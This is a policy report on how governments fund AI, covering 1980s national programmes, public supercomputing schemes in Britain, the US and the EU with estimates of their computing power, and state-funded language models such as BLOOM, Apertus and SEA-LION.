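Three programmes in the 1980s tried to build something like today's AI. None had a comparison group, so judgements of their effects come from participants, historians and official reviewers.

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes its technical goal as computers built to process knowledge. These machines would reason from stored facts and rules. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers, many on loan from computer manufacturers. They built specialised computers, some with many processors working in parallel, and programming languages based on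 formal logic.

The FGCS project's technology worked, but industry had little use for it. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few customers wanted a special machine for logic. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who knew the project's researchers, still praised its use of logic to design hardware and software together, and its large gains in speed from parallel processing, in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answer the commercial criticism by arguing that the state was paying for basic research to benefit the international community, and never aimed to make industry more competitive. That is a fair defence of the project against its own targets, but in making it they also concede that the project didn't change what Japanese companies made.

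The project had more effect on other governments. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, by a European Commission adviser who had worked at the institute, credits the project with changing how Europe conducted information technology research. The author was not neutral, but the timing fits this claim, since the British programme followed within a year.

Britain's Alvey programme ran from 1983 to 1988. The computer industry had asked for an inquiry because it feared foreign competition, according to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1983). *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) gives the programme's budget as £350 million over five years. A little over half came from the state and the rest from industry. Companies and universities collaborated on microchips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and ways for people to use computers.

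Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme for most of its life, later argued in *Look Back in Alvey* that paying for research is not enough to build a high-technology industry. Alvey brought companies and universities closer together and left a pool of skilled people, but its effect on the industry was smaller than its founders had hoped. The companies did not last long enough to make much use of the results. GEC and Siemens took over Plessey, a large participant, in 1989, and Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's main computer maker, in 1990.

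The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which also funded SEMATECH. DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It wanted to demonstrate them in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The vehicle slowly followed a road at a test site near Denver before DARPA dropped it. In their history of the initiative, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that it never came near machine intelligence but did help to establish parallel computing.

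Some of the research outlasted the plan. At Carnegie Mellon University, DARPA-funded work on driving led to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1989 that learned to steer from camera images. In speech recognition, DARPA and the government's standards laboratory gave every funded team the same recordings and scored all the systems the same way. Before that, each laboratory had chosen its own test, so nobody could tell whose system was better. Companies later took part in the government's tests, and AI researchers in industry still compare models on shared benchmarks. Researchers also took the work into companies. Kai-Fu Lee, whose doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon was a DARPA-funded speech recogniser, went to Apple in 1990, and Xuedong Huang, a colleague from the same group, started Microsoft's speech research in 1993.

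These later careers do not prove that the programme was decisive, because Apple and Microsoft wanted speech recognition and could have trained their own researchers, though probably some years later. Shared testing is stronger evidence that the programme mattered, because it solved a problem that no single company had much reason to solve.

### When missions moved industry

Where the state was the main buyer, companies built what it asked for. The armed forces were waiting for OSRD's radar, and NASA was the only customer for a moon rocket. According to the economist John Tilton, the US government bought the entire American output of integrated circuits in 1962 and still bought 37% in 1968, after the average price had fallen from $50 to just over $2. But a government can also influence industry without buying anything. The NIH does so by publishing research, and the Department of Energy helped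 small firms without buying their products. No government now has NASA's position as a buyer in frontier AI, where most of the revenue comes from businesses and private users.

The table shows mixed evidence on whether public funding must be large compared with private spending to change an industry. The comparisons are rough because the private totals measure different things.

| Programme | Public money compared with private | Effect on companies |
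|---|---|---|
| NIH | 28% of US medical research in 2008; drug and biotechnology firms paid for 52% | More patents, half of them for other diseases |
| SEMATECH | Less than 5% of members' research spending | Joint testing that members kept paying for |
| Fifth Generation | Less than 1% a year of research spending in its industry | Few products |
| US federal AI funding | About 2% of private AI investment | Studied in the same way by nobody |

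The Japanese figure comes from an encyclopedia article, *Fifth Generation Computer*. SEMATECH was small compared with its members' budgets but still changed how they worked. The energy grants were tiny nationally but large for the firms that won them, and a grant's effect seems to depend more on the firm's other funding options than on the national total. Subsidies would therefore probably have less effect on frontier developers, which have plenty of other options.

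Companies also have to be able to use the results. Drug firms employ scientists who read NIH-funded papers, and the engineers SEMATECH borrowed took what they had learned back to their companies. Fifth Generation machines, by contrast, would have required customers to abandon their existing software. Even easy access to research doesn't guarantee commercial success. Alvey's corporate partners were involved in the research as it happened, but most still failed to turn it into successful products. Frontier AI developers are better placed to use published research than almost any industry before them, since their researchers can test a method within days of reading about it. But who pays for research affects whether it is published. In the NBER summary, Howell reports that academics at 22 American universities who lost federal funding moved towards private funders, published less and were twice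 as likely to appear on a patent.

State funding also seems to help more when research is early and uncertain. Small energy grants had their largest effects on firms with an untested idea and little money. But the Fifth Generation project was also very early and uncertain, while SEMATECH improved factories that were already running. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition, because investors will now fund very uncertain work if it might produce a better model. They have less reason to fund research that mainly benefits the public, such as studying whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

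In nearly every success, the state also wanted companies to have more of something they already wanted: patents for drug firms, factories that waste fewer chips for chipmakers, and cash for start-ups. None of the studies above measured a company giving up revenue or delaying a product because of publicly funded research. A frontier developer may have to do so when it adds a safeguard or postpones a launch, so even the strong results for the NIH carry over only to measures that companies find useful or cheap.

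### Small programmes that supplied what firms lacked

Governments cannot outspend frontier developers the way NASA outspent everyone else in space. Supporters of public programmes can reply that some of the cheapest interventions had lasting effects because they supplied something companies could not easily get on their own.

SEMATECH is the best evidence for this. Its members could afford to test equipment, and did, but they had no place where competitors could agree on what the next machines should do. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists industry-wide roadmaps and better relations between chipmakers and their suppliers among the consortium's main achievements. Intel reportedly believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. The estimate is Intel's own, but the company had reason to judge the benefit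 carefully because it was one of the firms deciding whether to keep paying.

In DARPA's speech recognition tests, a government laboratory with no product to sell compared the systems. Companies could build recognisers, but they had little reason to trust the scores their rivals reported for themselves. Running the comparison cost a small fraction of what it cost to build the systems.

Frontier developers have money, chips and staff, but they may lack an outside tester that competitors and the public trust, knowledge that only security agencies hold, or a safe way to share information about dangerous faults with rivals. A government could supply any of these, but it would still need the developers to take part. SEMATECH's members could leave with two years' notice, and three did when the research no longer suited them.

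## Public computing power for AI research

A public AI supercomputer is a large collection of AI chips that a government buys and lets researchers and small companies use, usually for free. Frontier developers have little need of one because they own or rent much bigger machines. It can therefore influence them only through the work of its users. For instance, a university group might discover a weakness that most language models share, or a training method that companies want to copy.

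### From the tender to the published paper

The government first sets a budget and finds a host, normally a university or research centre with a suitable building and enough electricity. Manufacturers then bid for the contract. In September 2026 EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, chose the French manufacturer Bull to lead work on a machine called LUMI-AI (Kelly 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The French state had recently renationalised Bull, so the contract also supports a state-owned company.

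Governments can take longer than planned to buy computing power. Canada's government set aside C$40 million for computing when it renewed its AI strategy in 2021, to serve the researchers around its three national institutes. ISED's evaluators found delays of one to two years. Such delays matter more for AI chips than for most public works, because Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years. A late buyer either accepts older chips or revises the design, and researchers run smaller experiments in the meantime. Canada's 2024 budget includes C$2 billion for a much larger effort, but up to C$700 million of that is meant to help companies build data centres.

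The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes three routes through which Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has allocated computing time. The last column of the table converts the largest award on each route into the equivalent number of chips running day and night for the whole period.

| Route | Intended users | Largest award | Chips running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
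| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms developing products | 20,000 GPU-hours over three months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 150,000 GPU-hours over six months | About 34 |

The Innovator route closed to applications in January 2026, and the government plans other routes for larger projects. Everyone who gets computing time must do the work in the UK and aim to benefit the UK, but neither requirement concerns safety.

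Applicants usually have to explain why they need the computing hours they request. At the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), if reviewers like a proposal that is too big for the machine its author chose, staff try to fit it onto another, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Successful applicants submit their code to a queue, and scheduling software runs it when enough chips are free. Months later, the work may produce a paper, a dataset, a trained model or a product. Managers of these computing schemes can't control whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic notices the results, and they rarely have a reason to find out.

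### Britain's two machines and their evaluation

AIRR started with £250 million and two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 from Intel. In early 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics for £265,224 to evaluate the programme. The contract notice, DSIT's *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025), lists the objectives to be tested: better public access to computing power, which should lead to more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI, and "safer AI".

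The government published the results in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics judged the first phase a clear success and called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" for public infrastructure. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths of users said access had led to innovations or to new products or services.

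There is little reason to doubt that the government quickly delivered what it promised. The survey answers are weaker evidence, since users got an expensive resource for free. "New innovations, products or services" could mean anything from a cancer vaccine to a useful piece of code. The two-fifths also includes people who might have done the same work on another machine. Comparing users with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to distinguish these people from those who needed this one. This early evaluation covered the set-up and first period of operation, so later evaluators still have time to make that comparison.

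The number of projects is a poor measure of how much computing they used, because a week of testing code and a six-month attempt to train a model each count as one project. Dawn alone had supported more than 350 projects by the time ministers announced its upgrade, according to the UK government, though it had less than a sixth of AIRR's chips.

Salmon reports findings on skills, innovation and partnerships between universities and industry, but none on safer AI. That objective was the hardest to assess, because an evaluator would have to identify the projects that dealt with safety, check whether they produced anything new, and then find out whether a company used it. The first step requires only reading a list of projects. Publishing the number of safety projects would at least show whether safety research was a substantial or a rare use of the machines.

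Even good supercomputers age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking also overstates their standing as AI machines, because it includes only computers whose owners submit results, and most frontier developers do not. By then, Cambridge had a new supercomputer, Zenith, which raised the university's supercomputing power sixfold. HTN, a health technology news service, describes it as Dawn's replacement. The upgrade cost £36 million, according to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, so replacing a small system after a few years can be fairly cheap.

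The UK government wants to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Its *UK Compute Roadmap*, from July 2025, sets aside over £1 billion for this within a wider budget of up to £2 billion. Some of the new capacity will be rented from cloud companies, and UKRI has up to £250 million for this. That money is separate from the £250 million that paid for the first two machines. Capacity was sufficient during the period London Economics studied, but the consultants saw signs of strain as start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund began to use it.

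### Six pounds for every pound

A companion study estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public money. According to Salmon, this is a central estimate for Britain's public investments in AI computing more broadly, so it does not measure what Isambard-AI and Dawn have returned so far. The estimate probably comes from a second contract, worth £214,422.50, that DSIT (2025) gave London Economics to develop a framework for quantifying the benefits of such investments.

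The same consultants' estimate for another machine gives an idea of how these numbers arise. London Economics (2026) put the return on ARCHER2, the national supercomputer for general academic research, at £8.30 for every £1 over its five-year life. The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* gives the main components as £100 million to build the machine, £400 million in research funding, and more than £4.2 billion in benefits, of which about £3.7 billion came from academic research.

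Without the academic research, the remaining benefits come to about £500 million, roughly what the public spent. The high return therefore depends almost entirely on how economists value the research. They usually multiply the amount spent by an average from earlier studies of how public research raises productivity. This method is reasonable for a budget decision across a whole field, but it does not measure whether a given project succeeded. A project that found a way to detect deception in language models could get the same value per pound as one that failed completely.

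If the £6 figure rests on similar reasoning, it is evidence that AI computing is a sensible use of research money, provided AI research is about as productive as other research. It is not evidence about how frontier developers behave, because a new method that helped OpenAI train models faster would raise the economic return whether or not it made those models safer.

### An estimate of demand that does not add up

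The government also commissioned a forecast of how much AI computing the country will need. Salmon reports that Technopolis, another consultancy, estimates current British demand at 33–40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now used as a standard unit. At 8,760 hours a year, that equals 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running continuously. The forecast for 2031 is 1.1 trillion hours, or about 126 million chips.

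These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be 5 to 6 billion hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn together had 6,472 chips, so at most they could provide:

6,472 × 8,760 ≈ 57 million GPU-hours a year

The national programmes would have to provide about a hundred times that. Britain has other public machines, but not nearly enough to fill the gap. The 15% may be a share of users or of survey answers instead of hours, which would remove the contradiction but not make the total more plausible. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so four million of them would need about 2.8 gigawatts before cooling. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* implies that Isambard-AI and Dawn used about 0.01 gigawatts between them.

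The 33–40 billion figure is unexplained, so it would be unwise to base a spending decision on it. *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, by Technopolis and London Economics, has more useful findings on where people do their computing, from a survey of users' present and expected needs. Almost half of respondents used local or private clusters, and industry relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities supplied a little under a third of academic use. Technopolis cautions that people who already used the national machines were more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower. An academic who loses access to Isambard-AI can often compute elsewhere, though perhaps with fewer chips and a longer wait.

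### American researchers and their corporate donors

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in 2024 as a two-year pilot. Through it, the National Science Foundation (NSF) matches researchers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies, companies and charities, but NAIRR owns no large supercomputer. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF.

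Companies provide much of what it hands out. NSF's list of partners has Nvidia giving $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft giving $20 million in cloud credits. Amazon promised to support at least 20 projects. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later gave a million H100-hours, which NSF welcomed as a significant strengthening of the pilot. A million hours sounds like a great deal, but it comes to about 114 chips for a year:

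1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114

*The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the early pilot's computing power at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which projects could use for some 3.3 million hours in total. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of 2022, once, but not enough to train GPT-4, which followed in 2023. The total omits 750,000 hours that donors had not assigned to a particular system, but adding them would still not have provided enough for GPT-4.

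OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the end of the first year. That is about 30 times the supply that CSET had counted. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, was a partner in the pilot. Some researchers probably asked for more than they needed because they expected reviewers to cut their requests, but a thirtyfold gap is still strong evidence of unmet need.

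In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. According to Bruch (2026), the award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. It pays for running the portal, coordinating suppliers and helping users. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids, notes that the money cannot be spent on research or buying machines. Other NSF programmes and other agencies can still provide hardware, but the centre has no budget to replace a donor that leaves. Nvidia's pledge to the pilot alone was worth over four years of the centre's funding.

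Donating computing power gives the donors some influence over the research, even if they never ask for it. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on AI safety, testing and social effects. Researchers can use such credits to study how OpenAI's models answer questions, which is valuable, but OpenAI decides which models they can use and could decline to renew the offer. Anthropic gave ten researchers access to its Claude model for projects on climate change, which may help climate science but does little to help researchers scrutinise Claude. Donated cloud time also introduces young researchers to the donor's tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, warns that public computing schemes could subsidise incumbent companies, and advises governments to protect their plans from industry lobbying.

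NAIRR initially put a strong emphasis on safety. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and its topics included testing, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and resistance to attack. NSF still lists "interpretability, security and trust" among NAIRR's four goals, but the projects it publicises are mostly applications. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that identifies crop pests and software that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer, neither of which is likely to interest a frontier developer's safety team.

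A state that owns its machines doesn't need donated computing time, but it still depends on the companies that make the chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AIRR's corporate partners as AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia, all of them American. British academics also seek help from these companies directly. In August 2026 AMD agreed to explore giving up to £5 million in computing to an Oxford laboratory that does open research on frontier AI (Sencicle, 2026, *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford*). That agreement doesn't commit AMD to the gift, but the full £5 million would be about a seventh of the public money spent on upgrading the Cambridge supercomputer.

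### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The EU pools money from its own budget and from member states, so it can buy more computing power than most of those states could alone. By late 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories". Each combines a supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, small companies and researchers prepare data and train models. This help addresses a common problem in public computing, where people win time on a machine but lack the skill to use thousands of chips at once. The largest EuroHPC system, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI.

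The European Commission's planned gigafactories would each have around 100,000 advanced chips, meant for training very large models. This makes them the closest of the projects in this section to an attempt to match the frontier. Governments would share the cost with private investors, who will expect paying customers. A gigafactory could therefore become a subsidised commercial data centre unless the contracts reserve a substantial share of computing time for public research.

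### How far public machines are from the frontier

The amount of computation in a training run depends on four things:

computation = chips × top speed × share of that speed achieved × time

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each capable of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have long used for training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of this speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, the machine could do about 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year if one project had all of it and it never broke down.

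Outsiders have to estimate how much computation went into training most frontier models. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. By those estimates, Isambard-AI would need under four months to train GPT-4 and more than seven years to train Grok 4.

| Computing power | In H100-hours | Share of Grok 4's training |
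|---|---|---|
| Largest AIRR Innovator award | 150,000 | 0.04% |
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, released December 2024 | 2.8 million | 0.8% |
| Isambard-AI, a whole year | 48 million | 14% |
| All requests to NAIRR in its first year | Nearly 100 million | 28% |
| Grok 4 | About 350 million | 100% |

The table treats all the chips as H100s, which is nearly right for Isambard-AI and DeepSeek but only roughly right for the NAIRR requests. The total for Grok 4 depends on the 40% assumption. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, the same chips could have worked up to twice as fast, and Isambard-AI would need closer to four years than seven. But Grok 4 is well over a year old, and the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger. The figures also leave out the large amount of computing developers use for experiments before the final run.

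A team with all of Isambard-AI could have trained DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models of its time, in about three weeks. A public machine of this size is therefore big enough for serious work on language models, if the team is as good as DeepSeek's and the machine's managers give it exclusive use for three weeks. The usual awards are far smaller. Even 150,000 GPU-hours, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed, provides only about two-thirds of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

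Bigger public machines would narrow the gap, but they will arrive late. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about five months, and newer chips would do it faster. AIRR, at twenty times its original size, could do it in just over four months, but not until 2030, about five years after xAI. Both estimates again assume that one project uses the entire system, which no government has said it wants. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) predicts that by 2030 only a few countries will have enough money, chips and power to lead in AI. Researchers from the University of Oxford told Parliament in July 2026 that no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, and suggested that several could reach it together.

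### Science and scrutiny on smaller machines

Supporters of public computing can fairly object that nobody built these machines to compete with xAI. The University of Cambridge presents Zenith as a platform for AI in science, where researchers can combine simulations with AI models. Lux, the first supercomputer in the American government's Genesis Mission, opened in November 2026 for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather forecasting (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion*). OpenAI's lack of interest in a fusion project would not make the project a failure. Judged as scientific equipment, AIRR looks like good value even if the true return is well below £6 for every £1.

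The argument that public computing power helps academics scrutinise AI is more relevant to frontier development. Evidence submitted to Britain's *Future of compute review* argued that access to large-scale computing determines whose interests shape AI, and asked the government to give more of it to academics, especially those working on safety, security and beneficial uses. Much of that work needs fewer chips than training a frontier model. For example, a group can test whether a safety method can be undone by applying it to an open-weight model, training the model further on harmful examples and measuring how quickly the protection fails. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings by recording the numbers inside it as it runs, which requires its parameters and a modest number of chips. Thirty-four chips for six months would be enough for many such experiments, though probably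 not with the largest open-weight models.

Researchers need more than chips to study frontier models. The parameters of the leading American models stay on the developers' own computers, and public hardware doesn't give academics access to them. Outsiders can send these models questions on terms the developer sets, or they can study an open-weight model. Results from open-weight models will sometimes carry over, since most language models have a similar design, but a developer that dislikes a finding can still argue, often plausibly, that its newest model is different.

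Publicly funded computing could still influence companies as medical grants did, by producing research that they find useful. But neither Salmon's account of the AIRR evaluation nor NSF's descriptions of NAIRR include a case in which a frontier developer changed its training, safeguards or release plans because of a project on these machines. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the available results come mainly from counting projects and asking users. Evaluators could adapt the approach Azoulay and colleagues used for drugs by searching developers' papers and safety reports for work that came from public machines, then asking the companies' researchers whether any of it had mattered. For a few hundred projects, this would cost little compared with a supercomputer.

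Governments that want more influence could also change how they allocate computing time. The trade association techUK says the British government is already revising how it allocates AIRR, to direct more computing towards its chosen research priorities. Setting aside 5% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity for safety research would provide about 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough for 16 of the largest Innovator awards. This would delay some drug discovery and climate projects, but it would produce more research that a frontier developer could use to make a model safer.

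## Models built with public money

Besides lending out chips, some governments have paid for their own language models. None of the models below matched the best commercial models of its time, and several of the teams did not aim to. A public model project could still influence frontier developers by taking customers from them, giving them something to copy, or training people they later hire.

### Why a state would build its own

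Companies already sell access to better models than most states could train, so a government needs a reason to build its own. Language is a common one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by builders of the Swiss and Singaporean models, notes that many global models cover Khmer, Lao and Burmese poorly. Little text is available in these languages, and companies have too few paying customers who use them to justify collecting more.

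Independence has become a more urgent reason to build models with public money. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

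But a government can get much of this independence by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest Swiss model. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Many public services need only much smaller models. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) compared small models with a public agency's commercial chatbot and concluded that the small models performed about as well on well-defined tasks.

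Training a model from scratch makes more sense for a government that wants to know exactly what went into the model, or wants its own people to learn how to build one. It can also show companies that another way of working is possible. Lu and colleagues report that the Swiss team wanted to challenge an industry in which large companies collect vast amounts of data with little regard for who owns it.

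Public models are unlikely to take many customers from frontier developers. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 88% of the business market for direct access to language models.

### BLOOM in France

BLOOM was the first large attempt. It was built by BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face. The French state provided about €3 million worth of computing time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. Between March and July 2022, the team trained a model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, using 384 GPUs and about 1.1 million GPU-hours. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and the researchers documented its sources in detail. Anyone could download BLOOM, but the licence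 banned some uses, such as giving medical advice.

BLOOM's design was out of date almost as soon as training began. That month, Google's DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text they used. Its results implied about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, while BLOOM had about two. In a comparison that Stanford University published in November 2022, BLOOM scored far below OpenAI's best model and slightly below the original GPT-3 from 2020. Researchers used BLOOM for a while, but most open work moved to Meta's Llama models after their release in 2023.

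BLOOM may have had more influence through the people who worked on it than through the model itself. At least three of them, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, later joined the French start-up Mistral AI and helped build its Mixtral model. Few people in Europe had experience of such a large training run. But Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, so the company would probably have existed without BLOOM, perhaps with a slower start.

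### Apertus in Switzerland

Apertus is the most thorough attempt so far to build a large model by different rules. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the centre committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to this and related models, and the board that oversees the federal universities also contributed.

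*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English. The final training run for the larger version took around 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the operations estimated for GPT-4 and 1/74 of those estimated for Grok 4.

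Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated programs which pages not to collect. Developers that respect these files normally check them when they collect pages. The Swiss team applied the instructions in place in January 2025 to older collections too, so an owner who objected in 2024 could get pages from earlier years removed. The team also reduced the risk that Apertus would repeat its training text. During training, software compares the model's prediction for each token with the real one and corrects the model. The Swiss software skipped this step for some tokens in every passage, which made it hard for the model to learn a passage word for word. In tests, this worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

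Anyone can use Apertus commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team also published its code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private. But in the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress that people also need computing power and skill to run an open model. One non-profit uses donated computing power to offer public models for free.

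Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that people can download. The table gives some of their results, as percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
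| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Even on questions about Switzerland, Apertus did worse than Llama 3.3, an American model that was nine months older. It trailed closed models by far more. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would score 25%, Apertus scored 30.6%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month before Apertus, scored about 85% on a harder subset of the same questions.

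These scores make Apertus a less persuasive example, because a company might conclude from them that respecting website owners' wishes produces a weak model. OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2, also has public training data, yet it beat Apertus in general knowledge and mathematics with fewer than half the parameters. The Swiss team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that helps other models with mathematics and programming, so its data rules can explain only part of the gap.

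A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues, from the same Swiss programme, shows more clearly how those rules affect performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the pages whose owners had objected. Leaving the pages out caused almost no loss of general knowledge, but performance fell in specialist fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. It is unclear whether this would hold for a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

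Apertus has found some users. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative versions. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, some of them too sensitive to send to a foreign company. Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested Apertus, had not yet used it for clients because the model too often gave answers that its sources did not support. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was two years behind the best American models at launch.

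Version 1.5, from July 2026, can also work with images and reasons better. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Those companies learn a great deal from the people who use their products, and a university has few such users. The developers are trying to make up for this with help from the Swiss company Proton, which will pass on feedback that users of its AI assistant choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

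The Apertus project also trains students. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), points out that few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model during their degree. The project may influence frontier companies most directly through these students, but they have only just begun their careers.

### OpenEuroLLM and SEA-LION

OpenEuroLLM is a three-year project that began in February 2025. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres plan to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others, using Europe's public supercomputers for training. The budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. Divided equally, the total is about €620,000 a year for each partner, enough for a small research team. The project's early releases were small models for comparing training data in different languages.

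The EU and its member states pay for several other language models at the same time. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that such efforts have produced models that are good at particular languages, but have divided scarce resources among so many projects that none had enough computing power for a frontier model.

Singapore first trained models from scratch, then found a cheaper method. Lu and colleagues explain that the government decided in late 2022 to learn how to build language models. Meta's first Llama model was not yet available for commercial use, so AI Singapore, a national programme, trained two small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and released them in 2023 as the first version of SEA-LION.

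Better open-weight models then appeared with more generous licences. For its second and third versions, the team further trained American companies' models on text from Southeast Asia. Some of this material did not exist online, so researchers did field interviews, for example about farming. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eightieth of what the final training run for Apertus used. A British research group could do that with about half of the largest Innovator award on AIRR. The fourth version is smaller, at 27 billion parameters, because many users in the region could not afford to run the larger one.

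This method gives a small state a useful model at low cost, but relies on other developers continuing to publish their parameters. AI Singapore has since reduced that risk slightly by also building a version on Apertus. Its head of products told Ibrahim that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

### Japan, South Korea and India

The larger Asian programmes mostly support companies. Since 2024, Japan's economy ministry has paid part of domestic developers' computing costs through its GENIAC scheme. The scheme also supported a public research institute, the National Institute of Informatics, which released a fully open model with 172 billion parameters in December 2024. The institute reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then two years old, on Japanese tests. A year after the release, the Japanese press reported a much bigger plan, worth about 1 trillion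 yen over five years, for a new company to develop a model with a trillion parameters.

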